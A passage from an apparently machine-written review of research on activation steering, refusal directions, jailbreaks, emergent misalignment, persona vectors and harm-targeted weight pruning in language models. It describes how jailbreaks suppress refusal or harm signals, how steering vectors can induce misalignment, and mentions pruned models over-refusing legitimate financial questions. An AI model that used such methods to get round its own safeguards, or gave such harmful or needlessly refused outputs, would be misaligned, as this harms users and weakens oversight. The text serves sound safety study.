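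Successful jailbreaks lowered perceived harm in most of the models, but the size of the drop didn't predict how often a type of jailbreak succeeded. Jailbreaks based on distraction or poetry lowered perceived harm the most, yet the poetry type succeeded on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B. One type of role-play jailbreak hardly lowered it in Qwen and still succeeded about 96% of the time. The averages for perceived harm include only successful attempts. Comparing successes and failures within each type would show more clearly whether lower perceived harm is associated with success.

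Steering also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 16 points in Qwen, the model in which the jailbreak vectors worked best. Most of the steered replies were direct refusals, so lost ability is unlikely to be the main reason harmful output fell, but it may have contributed.

Chua and colleagues suggest why perceived harm is only loosely related to whether a jailbreak succeeds. In Llama 3.1 8B, jailbreaks that assign the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. Jailbreaks that disguise a request as code suppressed both signals, and those that reword it suppressed the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal stayed active. This last result is hard to reconcile with a simple two-step account, because a model with an active refusal signal should refuse. A projection at one late layer may be a poor measure of the final decision.

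The harmfulness signal returned while the model was writing its answer, strongly for the persona and rewording classes and weakly for code. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the harm too late to change its answer. However, they derived the direction used to measure this signal in the answer by contrasting harmful and harmless text, so it may detect dangerous subject matter even when the model has not judged its answer to be wrong.

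If a jailbreak works by suppressing the model's judgement that a request is harmful, adding the harmfulness direction back should restore refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested this on one class of jailbreak. Adding the direction raised refusal by 17 to 34 points more than adding a random vector of the same length, but the paper found no combination of layer and strength that restored refusal selectively.

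### Differences between categories of harm

A model might represent the harmfulness of fraud, violence and hate speech differently but refuse all three through one process. Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each category in a set of harmful instructions. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for the other categories. The corresponding average for the refusal directions was 0.89.

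They then used the reply inversion task on harmful instructions from this one category, subtracting harmfulness directions built from various categories. The directions from the same category and from adult content both changed the answer to "No" on every instruction. The direction from political campaigning did so on only 32%, and the average over all categories did so on 52%. These results are for the best layer in each case, on one test category in one model.

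Zhao and colleagues' prompt detector shows a similar pattern but is harder to interpret. It labels a prompt harmful if its activation at t_inst is closer to the harmful average than to the harmless one. On a set of OpenAI text covering eight kinds of harm, the Qwen2 version caught 20% to 51% of each kind, rising to 83% to 95% after a few examples of the relevant kind were added to the harmful average. Most of this text isn't phrased as instructions, so the added examples may have made the detector sensitive to their style as well as their category. The Llama 2 version caught about 80% or more of each kind without added examples, which Zhao and colleagues link to its more uniform harmfulness directions. But it labelled only 35% of safe prompts as safe on another dataset, so it may simply flag too much.

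Joad and colleagues built refusal directions from a wider range of requests, and those directions were less alike than this. Their shared effect on refusal matters more here than the angles between them.

The two accounts therefore predict different results for a vector aimed at one category, such as one built from requests for help with fraud. If the vector works by making the model judge requests as more harmful, harmful answers should fall most for fraud and closely related crimes, and the extra refusals of harmless requests should mostly concern money and identity. If it works through refusal, it should also affect hate speech, weapons and cooking questions. Breaking down the scores by category is easy because most safety benchmarks already label their prompts. An uneven fall would not be conclusive, because categories differ in how close the unsteered model already is to refusing. The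 transfer test covered only subtraction, so adding a category's harmfulness direction may not be equally selective.

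## Steering that suppresses a harmful persona or trait

Most of the experiments so far used requests for dangerous help, which a model should usually refuse. Ordinary questions are a better test of whether steering removed a harmful trait, because they have many good answers and refusing them would be odd. For example, a user might say they are bored or ask for ten ways to make money quickly. If a model suggested robbing a bank before steering and suggests freelance work afterward, extra refusal can't explain the change. Researchers also need to check that refusals and broken answers haven't become more common.

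### Emergent misalignment

These tests need a model that gives malicious answers to innocent questions. One way to make one is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and it began giving malicious replies to unrelated questions.

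Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested making quick money by robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting cash.

Fine-tuning on bad advice might make a model broadly misaligned by removing its refusals. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Before fine-tuning, that version gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, but only in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the safety-trained model. The malicious answers therefore don't come from a loss of refusals.

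### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model to find out what had changed inside the model. They ran it on the chat model before and after fine-tuning, using 44 test questions, and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features, adding the feature's direction at every token, to see which made it misaligned. For the 40 strongest, they tried a range of strengths and kept the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. This left ten features, and the most effective was number 10 in the original ranking.

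In ordinary text, feature 10 is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it responds to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without limits. Its peak activation is higher on a random jailbreak of this kind than on a random harmless prompt 96% of the time. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature.

Adding the feature's direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The suppression result is useful because the researchers had shortlisted features mainly by the effect of adding them. However, they used the same 44 questions to rank the features, choose the steering strengths and measure the effect, so the effect might be weaker on new questions.

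Further findings support the persona explanation. Steering the original model towards the toxic persona made the bad advice in the training sets more probable and almost all of the good advice less probable. Activating the persona feature therefore directly reduces the loss when fine-tuning on bad advice. The feature's effects are also fairly specific. Steering towards it produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, whereas steering towards a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce errors. A vector that simply damaged the model would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

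The study largely rules out incoherence as an explanation. The researchers capped incoherence at 10% and replaced incoherent answers with new samples before computing the misalignment score. Every question can then still contribute an answer, which mostly avoids averaging over a changed set of prompts. The grader also treats obviously absurd or satirical answers as incoherent, so a joke about robbing banks doesn't count as a safe answer.

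Refusals are less well controlled. The grader has a separate label for them, but the main steering results include only the misalignment score, which doesn't count refusals as misaligned. About 30% of the questions concern unethical advice or dangerous activities, where a cautious model might well refuse. The rest include requests for help with a hangover and questions about political beliefs. Refusals are unlikely to explain a large improvement across all the questions, but only comparing refusal rates with and without steering could rule this out.

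A model can also score low on misalignment across 44 questions while its toxic persona feature remains more active than normal. Wang and colleagues took a model misaligned by training on insecure code and trained it further on good health advice. Its misalignment score fell to 0.5% within 140 examples, but the feature stayed more active than in the original model. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero.

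### An earlier study of social bias

In *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 SAE features and measured the effect on social bias, another kind of harmful trait. Steering between −5 and 5 on their scale could change the bias scores without much loss of general ability. Beyond that range, performance declined, and at the extremes the model became unusable.

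Steering often affected more than the bias named in a feature's label. For example, steering with a feature for discussions of gender bias also changed the score for age bias. A feature associated with neutrality lowered bias on nine social dimensions. This makes the feature more useful, but its effect is harder to describe as removing one prejudice.

The bias test was multiple choice, and the unbiased answer to a question with too little information is that nobody can tell. A feature that made the model choose this option more often would lower the bias score even if the model's prejudices were unchanged. Guessing at random would also lower it. The study therefore does not rule out a general shift towards non-committal answers or, at strong settings, damage to the model.

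### Persona vectors

Researchers using an SAE must search many features for one that matches the trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Persona Vectors*, instead start from a written description of a trait such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. A language model turns the description into system prompts that encourage or discourage the trait, along with test questions and a scoring rubric. The researchers then run the target model under both kinds of prompt, keep the answers that followed the prompt, and build a difference-in-means vector from the answers with and without the trait.

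The averages cover the answer tokens, and both groups answer the same questions, so differences in subject matter should mostly cancel. Differences in refusal may remain, though. If some of the non-evil answers are refusals, the vector points partly from refusal towards compliance, and subtracting it will add some refusal.

The main tests used Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. After fine-tuning had made these models more evil, subtracting the evil vector during generation lowered the trait score, and stronger steering lowered it further. But the models' accuracy on MMLU, a test of general ability, also fell.

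The researchers preserved more of the model's general ability by adding the evil vector while fine-tuning on the bad data, instead of subtracting it afterwards. Because the vector already pushes the activations towards evil, training needs to change the weights less in that direction. When the researchers then removed the vector, the model showed less of the trait than it would have after ordinary fine-tuning.

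With this method, no vector is active when the model answers the test questions, so steering can't be breaking the text at that point. The researchers also rated coherence separately. Refusals are still a possible confound, since neither a lower evil score nor a stable MMLU score shows whether the model replaced evil answers with good ones or with refusals.

### Restoring honesty, compassion and civility

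Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used hostile system prompts to make models misbehave and used steering to undo the misbehavior. The honesty prompt told the model that it had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and should deflect questions about it. Other prompts told the model to be dismissive of distressed users or to insult the people a user mentions.

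The researchers trained a classifier to separate the activations of good answers from those of bad ones. Its weights give a direction v̂ of length one, and its decision boundary gives a threshold m on that direction. Let ρ = h·v̂ be an activation's position along v̂. They compared three ways of steering:

- Uniform steering adds αv to every token, where v points along v̂ and its length is the distance between the two groups.
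- Target steering changes only tokens with ρ < m and moves them to a fixed position s: h' = h + (s − ρ)v̂.
- Mirror steering also changes only tokens with ρ < m but moves them in proportion to their distance from the boundary: h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂.

If m = 2, s = 5 and α = 1, target steering moves tokens at 0 and 1.9 to 5, while mirror steering moves them to 4 and 2.1 respectively. Both leave a token at 3 unchanged, whereas uniform steering moves all three tokens by the same amount. In practice, target steering moves the tokens it changes a long way. In the best settings, s was 24 or 36 standard deviations beyond the average for good answers, though those standard deviations are for whole answers, which vary less than single tokens.

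A judge gave each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for the trait and one for coherence. Each table cell lists the trait score first, then the coherence score.

| Trait / coherence | Hostile prompt, unsteered | Uniform | Target | Mirror | Good prompt, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, honesty | 24 / 94 | 75 / 89 | 77 / 87 | 62 / 89 | 93 / 95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, compassion | 25 / 88 | 78 / 87 | 75 / 91 | 71 / 95 | 81 / 94 |
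| Llama 3.3 70B, non-toxicity | 20 / 86 | 85 / 91 | 83 / 94 | 79 / 91 | 89 / 94 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, honesty | 31 / 94 | 80 / 93 | 66 / 92 | 54 / 93 | 94 / 95 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, compassion | 20 / 91 | 71 / 95 | 77 / 95 | 78 / 95 | 83 / 95 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, non-toxicity | 21 / 91 | 86 / 92 | 92 / 94 | 93 / 95 | 92 / 94 |

The honesty scores are the best evidence here against a shift towards refusal. The judge scores each answer against the mistake the model has to disclose, and gives non-committal avoidance 45 to 59. Refusals alone therefore couldn't have raised the average to 75 or 77, though they could account for mirror steering's 54 on Qwen. A cold refusal to help a distressed user should also score badly on compassion. The non-toxicity scores can't rule out a shift towards refusal, because a refusal contains no insults and would probably score well.

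Herbster and colleagues report no refusal counts, but they compared steered and unsteered answers to ordinary instructions. For the non-toxicity vector on Llama, a judge preferred target-steered answers 44% to 51% of the time and mirror-steered answers 49% to 53%, where 50% means no loss. Widespread refusal would have produced much lower figures. Uniform steering won only 6% of comparisons at α = 3, the strength used for its score of 85. The comparison used a different layer, but it suggests that uniform steering may lower toxicity while making the model much worse at other tasks.

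The coherence scores rule out gibberish as the main reason for the improvement, but they do not measure other damage. With the honesty vector, Llama's MMLU accuracy fell from 82% to 79% under mirror steering and to 66% under target steering. Many neutral tokens lie below the honesty boundary in Llama, so target steering also alters text that needs no correction. In Qwen, the loss was less than one point.

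Length doesn't explain the results either. Llama's answers stayed about the same length under honesty steering, and with the two selective methods its compassionate answers were no longer than those from the good prompt. Uniform compassion steering lengthened them from about 360 tokens to 1,000, but only at α = 4 or more, at least twice the strength in the table. Qwen's steered answers were much shorter than those from its good prompt but still scored well for compassion.

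When a prompt tells the model to lie, steering may weaken that instruction rather than a dishonest trait, because it acts on the prompt as well as the answer. Llama's honesty reached 38 to 42 with steering on only the answer, compared with 62 to 77 with steering on every token. Much of the effect therefore depends on changing how the model processes its instructions.

They also tested models whose bad behaviour came from training. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, Llama gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time. Steering with the honesty vector lowered this to 24.2% with target steering and 20.8% with mirror steering. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the same vector raised honesty from 46% to 79% with target steering and 75% with mirror steering, compared with 56% for the original model. The vector therefore more than restored honesty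 but removed less than half of the misalignment, as one would expect if it affects honesty more than misbehaviour in general.

A model that becomes more honest can also perform worse, which makes honesty hard to tell apart from lost ability. In the deception game Among Us, steering the two impostors towards honesty raised their opponents' win rate from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirror steering. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to honesty because they say these methods cause no measurable loss of ability. But target steering with the same vector lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points, so some impostors may simply have played worse, a concern that applies less to the mirror result.

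### Adding misalignment with a vector

If a vector can suppress a harmful persona, a vector should also be able to induce one. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code and averaged the resulting change in activations on identical prompts. They then added three times this average to the original model's activations at a few middle layers while it processed the prompt and generated its first few tokens. The table shows the share of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT's prompt set that received a harmful and coherent answer.

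| Harmful, coherent answers (%) | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

Steering produced more harmful output than fine-tuning in every model, but by an uncertain amount. For Qwen3.5 27B, Cao and colleagues also report a rate of 33.6% in what appears to be the same setting, so the table's 3.5-point gap is smaller than the unexplained variation between their results. The multiplier of three also pushes these layers further than fine-tuning did on average.

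Some of the difference comes from incoherent answers by the fine-tuned models. When asked for fake shop reviews, the fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B printed irrelevant web code, which failed the coherence test and so didn't count as harmful. The steered model complied. Even the fine-tuned model's answers that did count contained much more unnecessary code than the steered model's.

In other cases, the fine-tuned model refused and the steered one didn't. One user wanted to shame people online for claiming to have mental health problems. The fine-tuned model declined in a single sentence, while the steered model gave five steps, including getting friends to join in. Another user wanted a false discrimination story to bring down a hair salon. The fine-tuned model refused on the grounds that this was illegal and wrong, while the steered model drafted the story, including an invented racist remark. Cao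 and colleagues selected these examples and don't report how often either model refused when the other complied. They also randomly sampled one answer per prompt, so some answers might have been different in a second run.

The original Qwen3.5 27B refused all 313 requests, so any vector that weakened refusal would raise the harmful rate, with or without a malicious persona. Betley and colleagues distinguished emergent misalignment from jailbreaking because their models could still refuse direct harmful requests while behaving badly on open questions. This study tested only direct requests, so its results can't distinguish the two or rule out a general change in refusal.

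Steering with a control vector from secure code produced no harmful answers, and the text stayed coherent, so the effect isn't common to all fine-tuning vectors. But the model fine-tuned on secure code gave harmful answers to 9.9% of the requests, so the average change in activations doesn't capture everything fine-tuning did.

The coherence rule excludes gibberish from the count of harmful answers, so a low count can simply mean that few answers were coherent. In a separate test on Qwen3.5 27B at layers 0 to 15, the harmful rate rose to 37.4% at α = 2.5, then fell to 12.8% at α = 3 and zero at α = 5. At α = 3, only 63 of the 313 answers were coherent, and 40 of those were harmful. At α = 5, only four were coherent. Cao and colleagues rightly deny that the fall shows the model had become safe again.

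The experiments only tested adding the vector. Subtracting it from a misaligned model might suppress malice, restore refusals or do both, and direct harmful requests couldn't distinguish these effects. It would help to ask open-ended questions and count refusals separately, or to test a model that has no refusals to restore.

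## Whether harm still falls when the model cannot refuse

In most of the steering experiments so far, the model could still refuse requests, so the fall in harm may have come from more frequent refusals. A researcher can test this by disabling refusal and repeating the intervention. If harm still falls, refusal can't be the whole explanation.

When the share of refusals R is near zero, the earlier formula for the harmfulness score, H = (1 − R − I) × q, becomes H ≈ (1 − I) × q. The score can then fall only if more answers are invalid or the valid ones are less harmful.

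Disabling refusal doesn't show whether steering adds refusal directly or changes the model's judgement of harm. A model that starts to judge a request harmful normally responds by refusing, so disabling refusal blocks the reduction in harm in both cases. If steering still reduces harmful output, that suggests it suppressed a trait, removed an ability or made the text incoherent.

Researchers also have to confirm that the model no longer refuses. When Joad and colleagues removed a refusal direction built from safety prompts, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of other requests, such as incomplete or unsupported ones. Disabling refusal may also push the model so far towards compliance that it cancels the effect of an intervention unrelated to refusal.

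### Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, ran this test by pruning the models, permanently setting a small number of weights to zero, rather than by steering activations. Their results are therefore evidence about whether the ability to write harmful answers can be separated from a model's other abilities, but they don't show that any steering vector acts on that ability.

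To choose the weights, they gave each weight W an importance score:

I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W, where L = −log p(harmful answer | request)

The loss L is high when the model gives the harmful answer a low probability. Setting W to zero changes the loss by roughly −I. If a weight is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, then I = −0.1, and removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1. The harmful answer becomes less probable, so the weight was helping to produce it. A positive score means the weight was making the harmful answer less probable. The usual version of this score takes the absolute value, which doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of weight. Orgad and colleagues kept the sign and pruned only weights with strongly negative scores.

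They averaged the scores over 412 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, with answers written by a copy of the same model that could not refuse. Then they scored every weight again on 412 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, after filtering out anything related to safety. This time they did use the absolute value, since a weight with a large influence in either direction deserves protection. The pruned set is

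S = S_harm(q) \ S_general(p)

that is, the top share q of weights for harmful answers, minus any that are also in the top share p for ordinary ones. It amounts to about 0.0005% of the parameters, or some 40,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

The main experiments used the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B and 32B. The models retained most of their general ability. Accuracy on TriviaQA quiz questions fell from 68% to 64% for Llama and from 69% to 65% for Qwen 14B.

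### Results with and without refusal

The table compares a milder jailbreak, under which the models could still refuse, with a condition in which the researchers had disabled refusal. It shows the largest fall in StrongREJECT score the researchers could get while losing no more than 10 points of TriviaQA accuracy. SFT (imitation of example answers), DPO (training on preferred and rejected answers) and RL (reinforcement learning) are successive training stages of OLMo 3 7B, an open model.

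| Chat model | Fall in harm, refusal possible (%) | Refusal rate before and after pruning, refusal possible (%) | Fall in harm, refusal disabled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.9 | 35 → 60 | 97.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96.3 | 87 → 99 | 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 94.0 | 87 → 88 | 91.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 90.4 | 40 → 82 | 39.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B, SFT | 82.4 | 46 → 96 | 38.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B, DPO | 98.0 | 79 → 99 | 94.1 |
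| OLMo 3 7B, RL | 99.1 | 87 → 98 | 95.6 |

When the models could refuse, pruning looked about equally successful in all of them. With refusal disabled, Mistral and the SFT version of OLMo lost more than half of the benefit, while Llama, the two Qwens and the later OLMo versions kept nearly all of it. Mistral and the SFT version of OLMo were also the models whose refusal rates rose most. Disabling refusal raised the unpruned Qwen 14B's harm score from 0.17 to 0.64, and pruning still removed almost all of that harm.

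Mistral's developers trained it to follow instructions but gave it no explicit safety training. Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training first teaches a model to refuse, and that further training then concentrates its ability to produce harmful answers in a compact set of weights that pruning can remove. They acknowledge that their comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the second step, because DPO may not be the relevant difference between the OLMo versions.

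The contrast between the OLMo versions also depends on how much accuracy the model is allowed to lose in pruning. In a separate table, Orgad and colleagues set this limit as a share of each model's original accuracy. With a limit of 10%, harm fell by 29% for SFT, 37% for DPO and 29% for RL, so the later versions did little better than the early one. With a limit of 20%, harm fell by 40%, 94% and 96%. The harmful-answer weights do seem more separable in the later versions, but removing them lowers the model's factual accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value.

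These percentages come from validation prompts in AdvBench, the source of the pruning data, and each is the best result among the settings tried. On 150 prompts from a different collection, HEx-PHI, harm still fell with refusal disabled, but by much less than 92% to 97%. The pruned Llama scored 0.35, compared with 0.67 before pruning, so about half of the harm remained. The pruned Qwen 14B scored 0.13 and the pruned Qwen 32B scored 0.46.

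### More refusal as well

Pruning also made the models refuse more, even though Orgad and colleagues had chosen the weights for their role in writing harmful answers. Across models and accuracy limits, refusal tended to rise more when harm under the milder jailbreak fell more (r = 0.656). So in ordinary use, some of the benefit probably comes through refusal.

The extra refusal spread to harmless requests, a change that standard ability tests would not detect. Orgad and colleagues wrote legitimate questions about financial advice, a subject close to those that models learn to refuse, such as insider trading. Llama's refusals rose from 2% to 70%, and its full-length answers dropped from 86% to 12%. The Qwen models refused at most 1.4% of the time, but Qwen 14B began 73% of its replies with an apology and Qwen 32B began 46% with one, usually before answering the question.

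After pruning, the models even refused to discuss harm. When asked to analyse why a request was harmful, Qwen 14B refused 1% of the time before pruning and 99% afterwards. A user who saw only the pruned model might reasonably conclude that the researchers had added a refusal vector. The results with refusal disabled are the main evidence that pruning did more than increase refusal.

### When only the harmful answers break

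Orgad and colleagues print four examples of what the pruned models wrote when they couldn't refuse. Both replies from Qwen 14B repeat a single letter. One reply from Llama is a fragment about a topic that is not "safe, legal, and healthy", and the other keeps repeating a garbled sentence about what "we must not" do. StrongREJECT scores text like this near zero, as it would a refusal.

It is unclear how often this happens, because the coherence ratings come from the milder jailbreak, under which the models could still refuse. In that test, the average coherence of replies to harmful requests fell from 0.96 to 0.75 for Qwen 14B and from 0.72 to 0.69 for Llama. Coherence on quiz questions stayed between 0.93 and 0.94 in both models, so coherence fell mainly on harmful requests, at least in Qwen.

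A model that becomes incoherent only on harmful requests shows input selectivity, unlike the general collapse that excessive steering produces. Orgad and colleagues compare pruning to the study of brain lesions, where an injury that destroys one skill and spares another is evidence that the two depend on different tissue. By that standard, a model that answers quiz questions fluently but writes nonsense about poisoning has lost a specific skill.

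The nonsense could also arise because pruning makes the model more inclined to refuse and the researchers then block refusal, leaving it unable to either refuse or comply. Llama's two replies, which read like broken refusals, fit this explanation well. Mistral and the SFT version of OLMo count against it. Pruning raised their refusal rates by 42 and 50 points, more than in any other chat model, yet much of their harmful output came back when refusal was disabled. If blocking a refusal were enough to break the text, these models should have produced nonsense too.

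Another explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that pruning might damage fluency on any narrow subject that the everyday instructions used to choose the protected weights don't cover. The pruned model also had trouble with financial questions, and Orgad and colleagues noticed that its answers to them were slightly less coherent. This suggests that the damage extends beyond harmful content. Pruning for a harmless subject, such as chess or gardening, with the same protection would show whether a model can lose fluency on that subject alone.

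If a model becomes incoherent mainly when answering harmful requests, that is evidence of a specific mechanism, but only in the sense that harmful answers depend on certain weights more than other answers do. It is weaker evidence than a fluent, harmless reply would be, and it doesn't show that the weights represent harm.

### Controls and transfer between harms

Orgad and colleagues also pruned random weights, taking the same number from every component of every layer, with the same distribution of sizes. Neither harm nor general ability changed noticeably. This control corresponds to steering with a norm-matched random direction, but it is lenient here because a model with billions of weights can lose such a tiny share at random without effect.

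A more demanding control removed about the same number of next-ranked weights instead of the chosen ones. Under the milder jailbreak, this reduced harm nearly as much as removing the chosen weights. With refusal disabled, it left considerably more harm, especially in the Qwen models. Removing the next-ranked weights may therefore reduce harm largely by making the model refuse, which the milder test alone would not have shown. In Llama, removing them also damaged instruction following more than removing the chosen weights did.

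Orgad and colleagues tested whether the method can remove any given ability by applying it to factual knowledge, with weights chosen from answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions. Accuracy and harmful output fell roughly in proportion. However, factual recall is a broad ability that harmful answers draw on, so this result is weak evidence about whether a narrower harmless skill could be removed without affecting other abilities. They accept that other separable abilities may exist.

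They also tested transfer from one kind of harm to another. They chose weights using requests from one category, such as malware, excluding any that also belonged to a second category, such as hate speech, and then tested on the second. Harm fell substantially for every pair. The weights selected for different categories consistently overlapped with each other, but had almost no overlap with weights for quiz questions. Transfer alone can't identify the mechanism, because different kinds of refusal share one process and extra refusal would therefore transfer between categories too. The overlap between the weights is more direct evidence that different harmful answers have something in common.

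The shared weights are spread across many layers. When only a contiguous quarter of the pruned layers in Llama stayed pruned, the score was at least 0.61, close to the unpruned model's 0.67. In the Qwen models, even pruning half of the layers had less effect than full pruning. Refusal depends on a much narrower band of layers. Adding a vector at one layer may therefore change refusal more easily than the ability to write harmful answers, though the vector's effects carry into every later layer.

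### Recognising and explaining harm

If pruning had erased what the models know about danger, they should have become worse at recognising it. To test this, the researchers bypassed the extra refusals and asked the models to classify harmful requests and harmless counterparts as harmful or not. They also asked the models to explain the harm, and a judge scored the explanations from 1 to 5.

| | Llama, before | Llama, pruned | Qwen 14B, before | Qwen 14B, pruned |
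|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts called harmful (%) | 99 | 100 | 99 | 90 |
| Harmless prompts called harmless (%) | 98 | 68 | 100 | 88 |
| Quality of explanations (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

The models still recognised most harmful requests and explained them reasonably well, so pruning did not remove their knowledge of the subject. Orgad and colleagues call the losses minimal, but this understates them. Llama called almost a third of the harmless prompts harmful, compared with 2% before pruning. This would be expected if pruning also shifted the model's judgement of harm, which other work has found to be partly separate from refusal. Such a shift could explain some of the extra refusals, but not the fall in harm when refusal is disabled.

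Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples partly restored the lost ability. The pruned models again produced replies in the form of harmful answers, but often without usable content. When asked for a tool to write fake reviews, one pruned model gave only a name and a one-sentence description. StrongREJECT still scored this reply 0.81, compared with 0.95 for the unpruned model's detailed specification, so the score can overstate how much ability has returned. Pruning seems to impair the models' ability to write harmful answers but leave the underlying knowledge in place.

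### Emergent misalignment

Open-ended questions allow a cleaner test because they don't call for a refusal. Orgad and colleagues used three sets of bad advice, on medicine, extreme sports and finance, each known to cause emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples from one set, had it answer 1,000 further prompts, and used those answers to score the weights. Then they pruned the original model and fine-tuned the pruned model on the same bad advice. They tested for emergent misalignment with eight unrelated questions. An answer counted as emergent misalignment if it fell outside the subject of the training data and GPT-4o scored it below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

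Pruning substantially reduced these answers, and pruning weights chosen using a different set of bad advice usually worked about as well. Random pruning had no such effect. Pruning limited how far the behaviour spread beyond the training subject, but it did not remove the ability to write bad advice, since the pruned models learned to give it on that subject as readily as unpruned ones.

Refusals and incoherent answers both count as free of misalignment under this definition, so a low rate could simply reflect more of either. The printed examples suggest that the pruned model can still give helpful, coherent answers. In one, a user said she had had enough of her husband. The unpruned model suggested stealing from him for leverage, while the pruned model suggested couples therapy in a reply that scored 98 for coherence.

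By contrast, pruning the weights for direct harmful requests reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally and by a smaller amount. This result fits poorly with the "unified mechanism" in the paper's title. Harmful answers seem to share weights across subjects, as does emergent misalignment, but the two sets of weights are largely different. A steering vector that suppresses a malicious persona might therefore do little against direct requests for dangerous help, and vice versa.

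### The missing steering experiment

No published study appears to have tested activation steering on a model whose ability to refuse had been disabled. Li and colleagues came closest when they removed the refusal component from their trait vectors, but they left the model's own ability to refuse intact, so their result doesn't show what the vectors would do in a model that can't refuse.

The experiment itself would be simple. A researcher would run the same harmful prompts through a model in four conditions, steered and unsteered, with refusal possible and with refusal disabled. Since disabling refusal raises the starting level of harm, she would compare relative falls:

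f = 1 − H(steered) / H(unsteered)

If f is 0.8 when the model can refuse and near zero when it can't, the vector worked through refusal, either directly or by changing the model's judgement. If f stays near 0.8, she would have to read the replies. Fluent, harmless answers would suggest that the vector suppressed a trait. Genuine but useless attempts to comply would suggest that it removed an ability, and loops or gibberish would suggest that it broke the model's text. The judge would need a separate label for invalid answers, and harmless prompts on the same subjects would show whether steering breaks the text there too.

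The tests should include a plain refusal vector, which ought to stop reducing harm when the model cannot refuse. If it still reduces harm, either some refusal has survived or the vector is damaging the text. The refusal rate also needs to be measured on more than one kind of prompt. In their study of steering dimensionality, Wang and colleagues used harmful requests alone, harmful requests with instructions to refuse, and harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything. A model that stops refusing only on the plain harmful requests might still have a way to refuse that the vector could activate.

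In a steering experiment, unlike a pruning one, disabling refusal by changing activations may also remove part of the steering vector, and that alone could eliminate the reduction in harm. Researchers could avoid this problem by repeating the experiment on a model that never had safety training, like the version of GPT-4o in OpenAI's persona study. The best vectors to test first are those for honesty, compassion and malice, because they seem most likely to work through something other than refusal.

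## Control directions and tests for side effects

Researchers can also test a steering vector without disabling refusal, by adding other vectors to the same model in the same way and comparing the results. Most of these control directions can show that the steering vector does more than disturb the model, but only one shows whether it does more than make the model refuse.

### Random directions

The usual control is a norm-matched random direction, a random vector of the same length as the steering vector, added at the same layer and tokens. If it reduces harmful answers just as much, any vector of that length would have had the same effect.

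A steering vector that beats the random-vector control could still work entirely through refusal, because a random vector contains almost no refusal component and a vector with even a modest one should beat it. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is zero on average, with a typical size of 1/√d. For d = 4,096, the width of many models with about 8 billion parameters, that is about 0.016. By the rough estimate given earlier, Li and colleagues' trait vectors had cosines of around 0.11 with the refusal direction, about seven times as large.

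Random vectors can also change how often a model complies with harmful requests. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) added random directions to chat models that had refused all 100 harmful requests in a test set. Harmful compliance rose from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the prompt. The judge counted incoherent replies as safe, so broken text did not inflate these figures. Ball and colleagues started with successful jailbreaks, and their random vectors stopped some of them. Because compliance started at 0% in the first experiment and 100% in the second, an untargeted disturbance would seem to weaken safety in the first and improve it in the second. Researchers who report a fall in harm should therefore give results for a random vector as well as for the unsteered model.

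One random vector is too few for a control, because its effect might happen to be unusually weak or strong. With 99 random vectors, a steering vector that is no more effective than a random one would have the largest effect in only 1 of 100 experiments on average.

### Random features and shuffled labels

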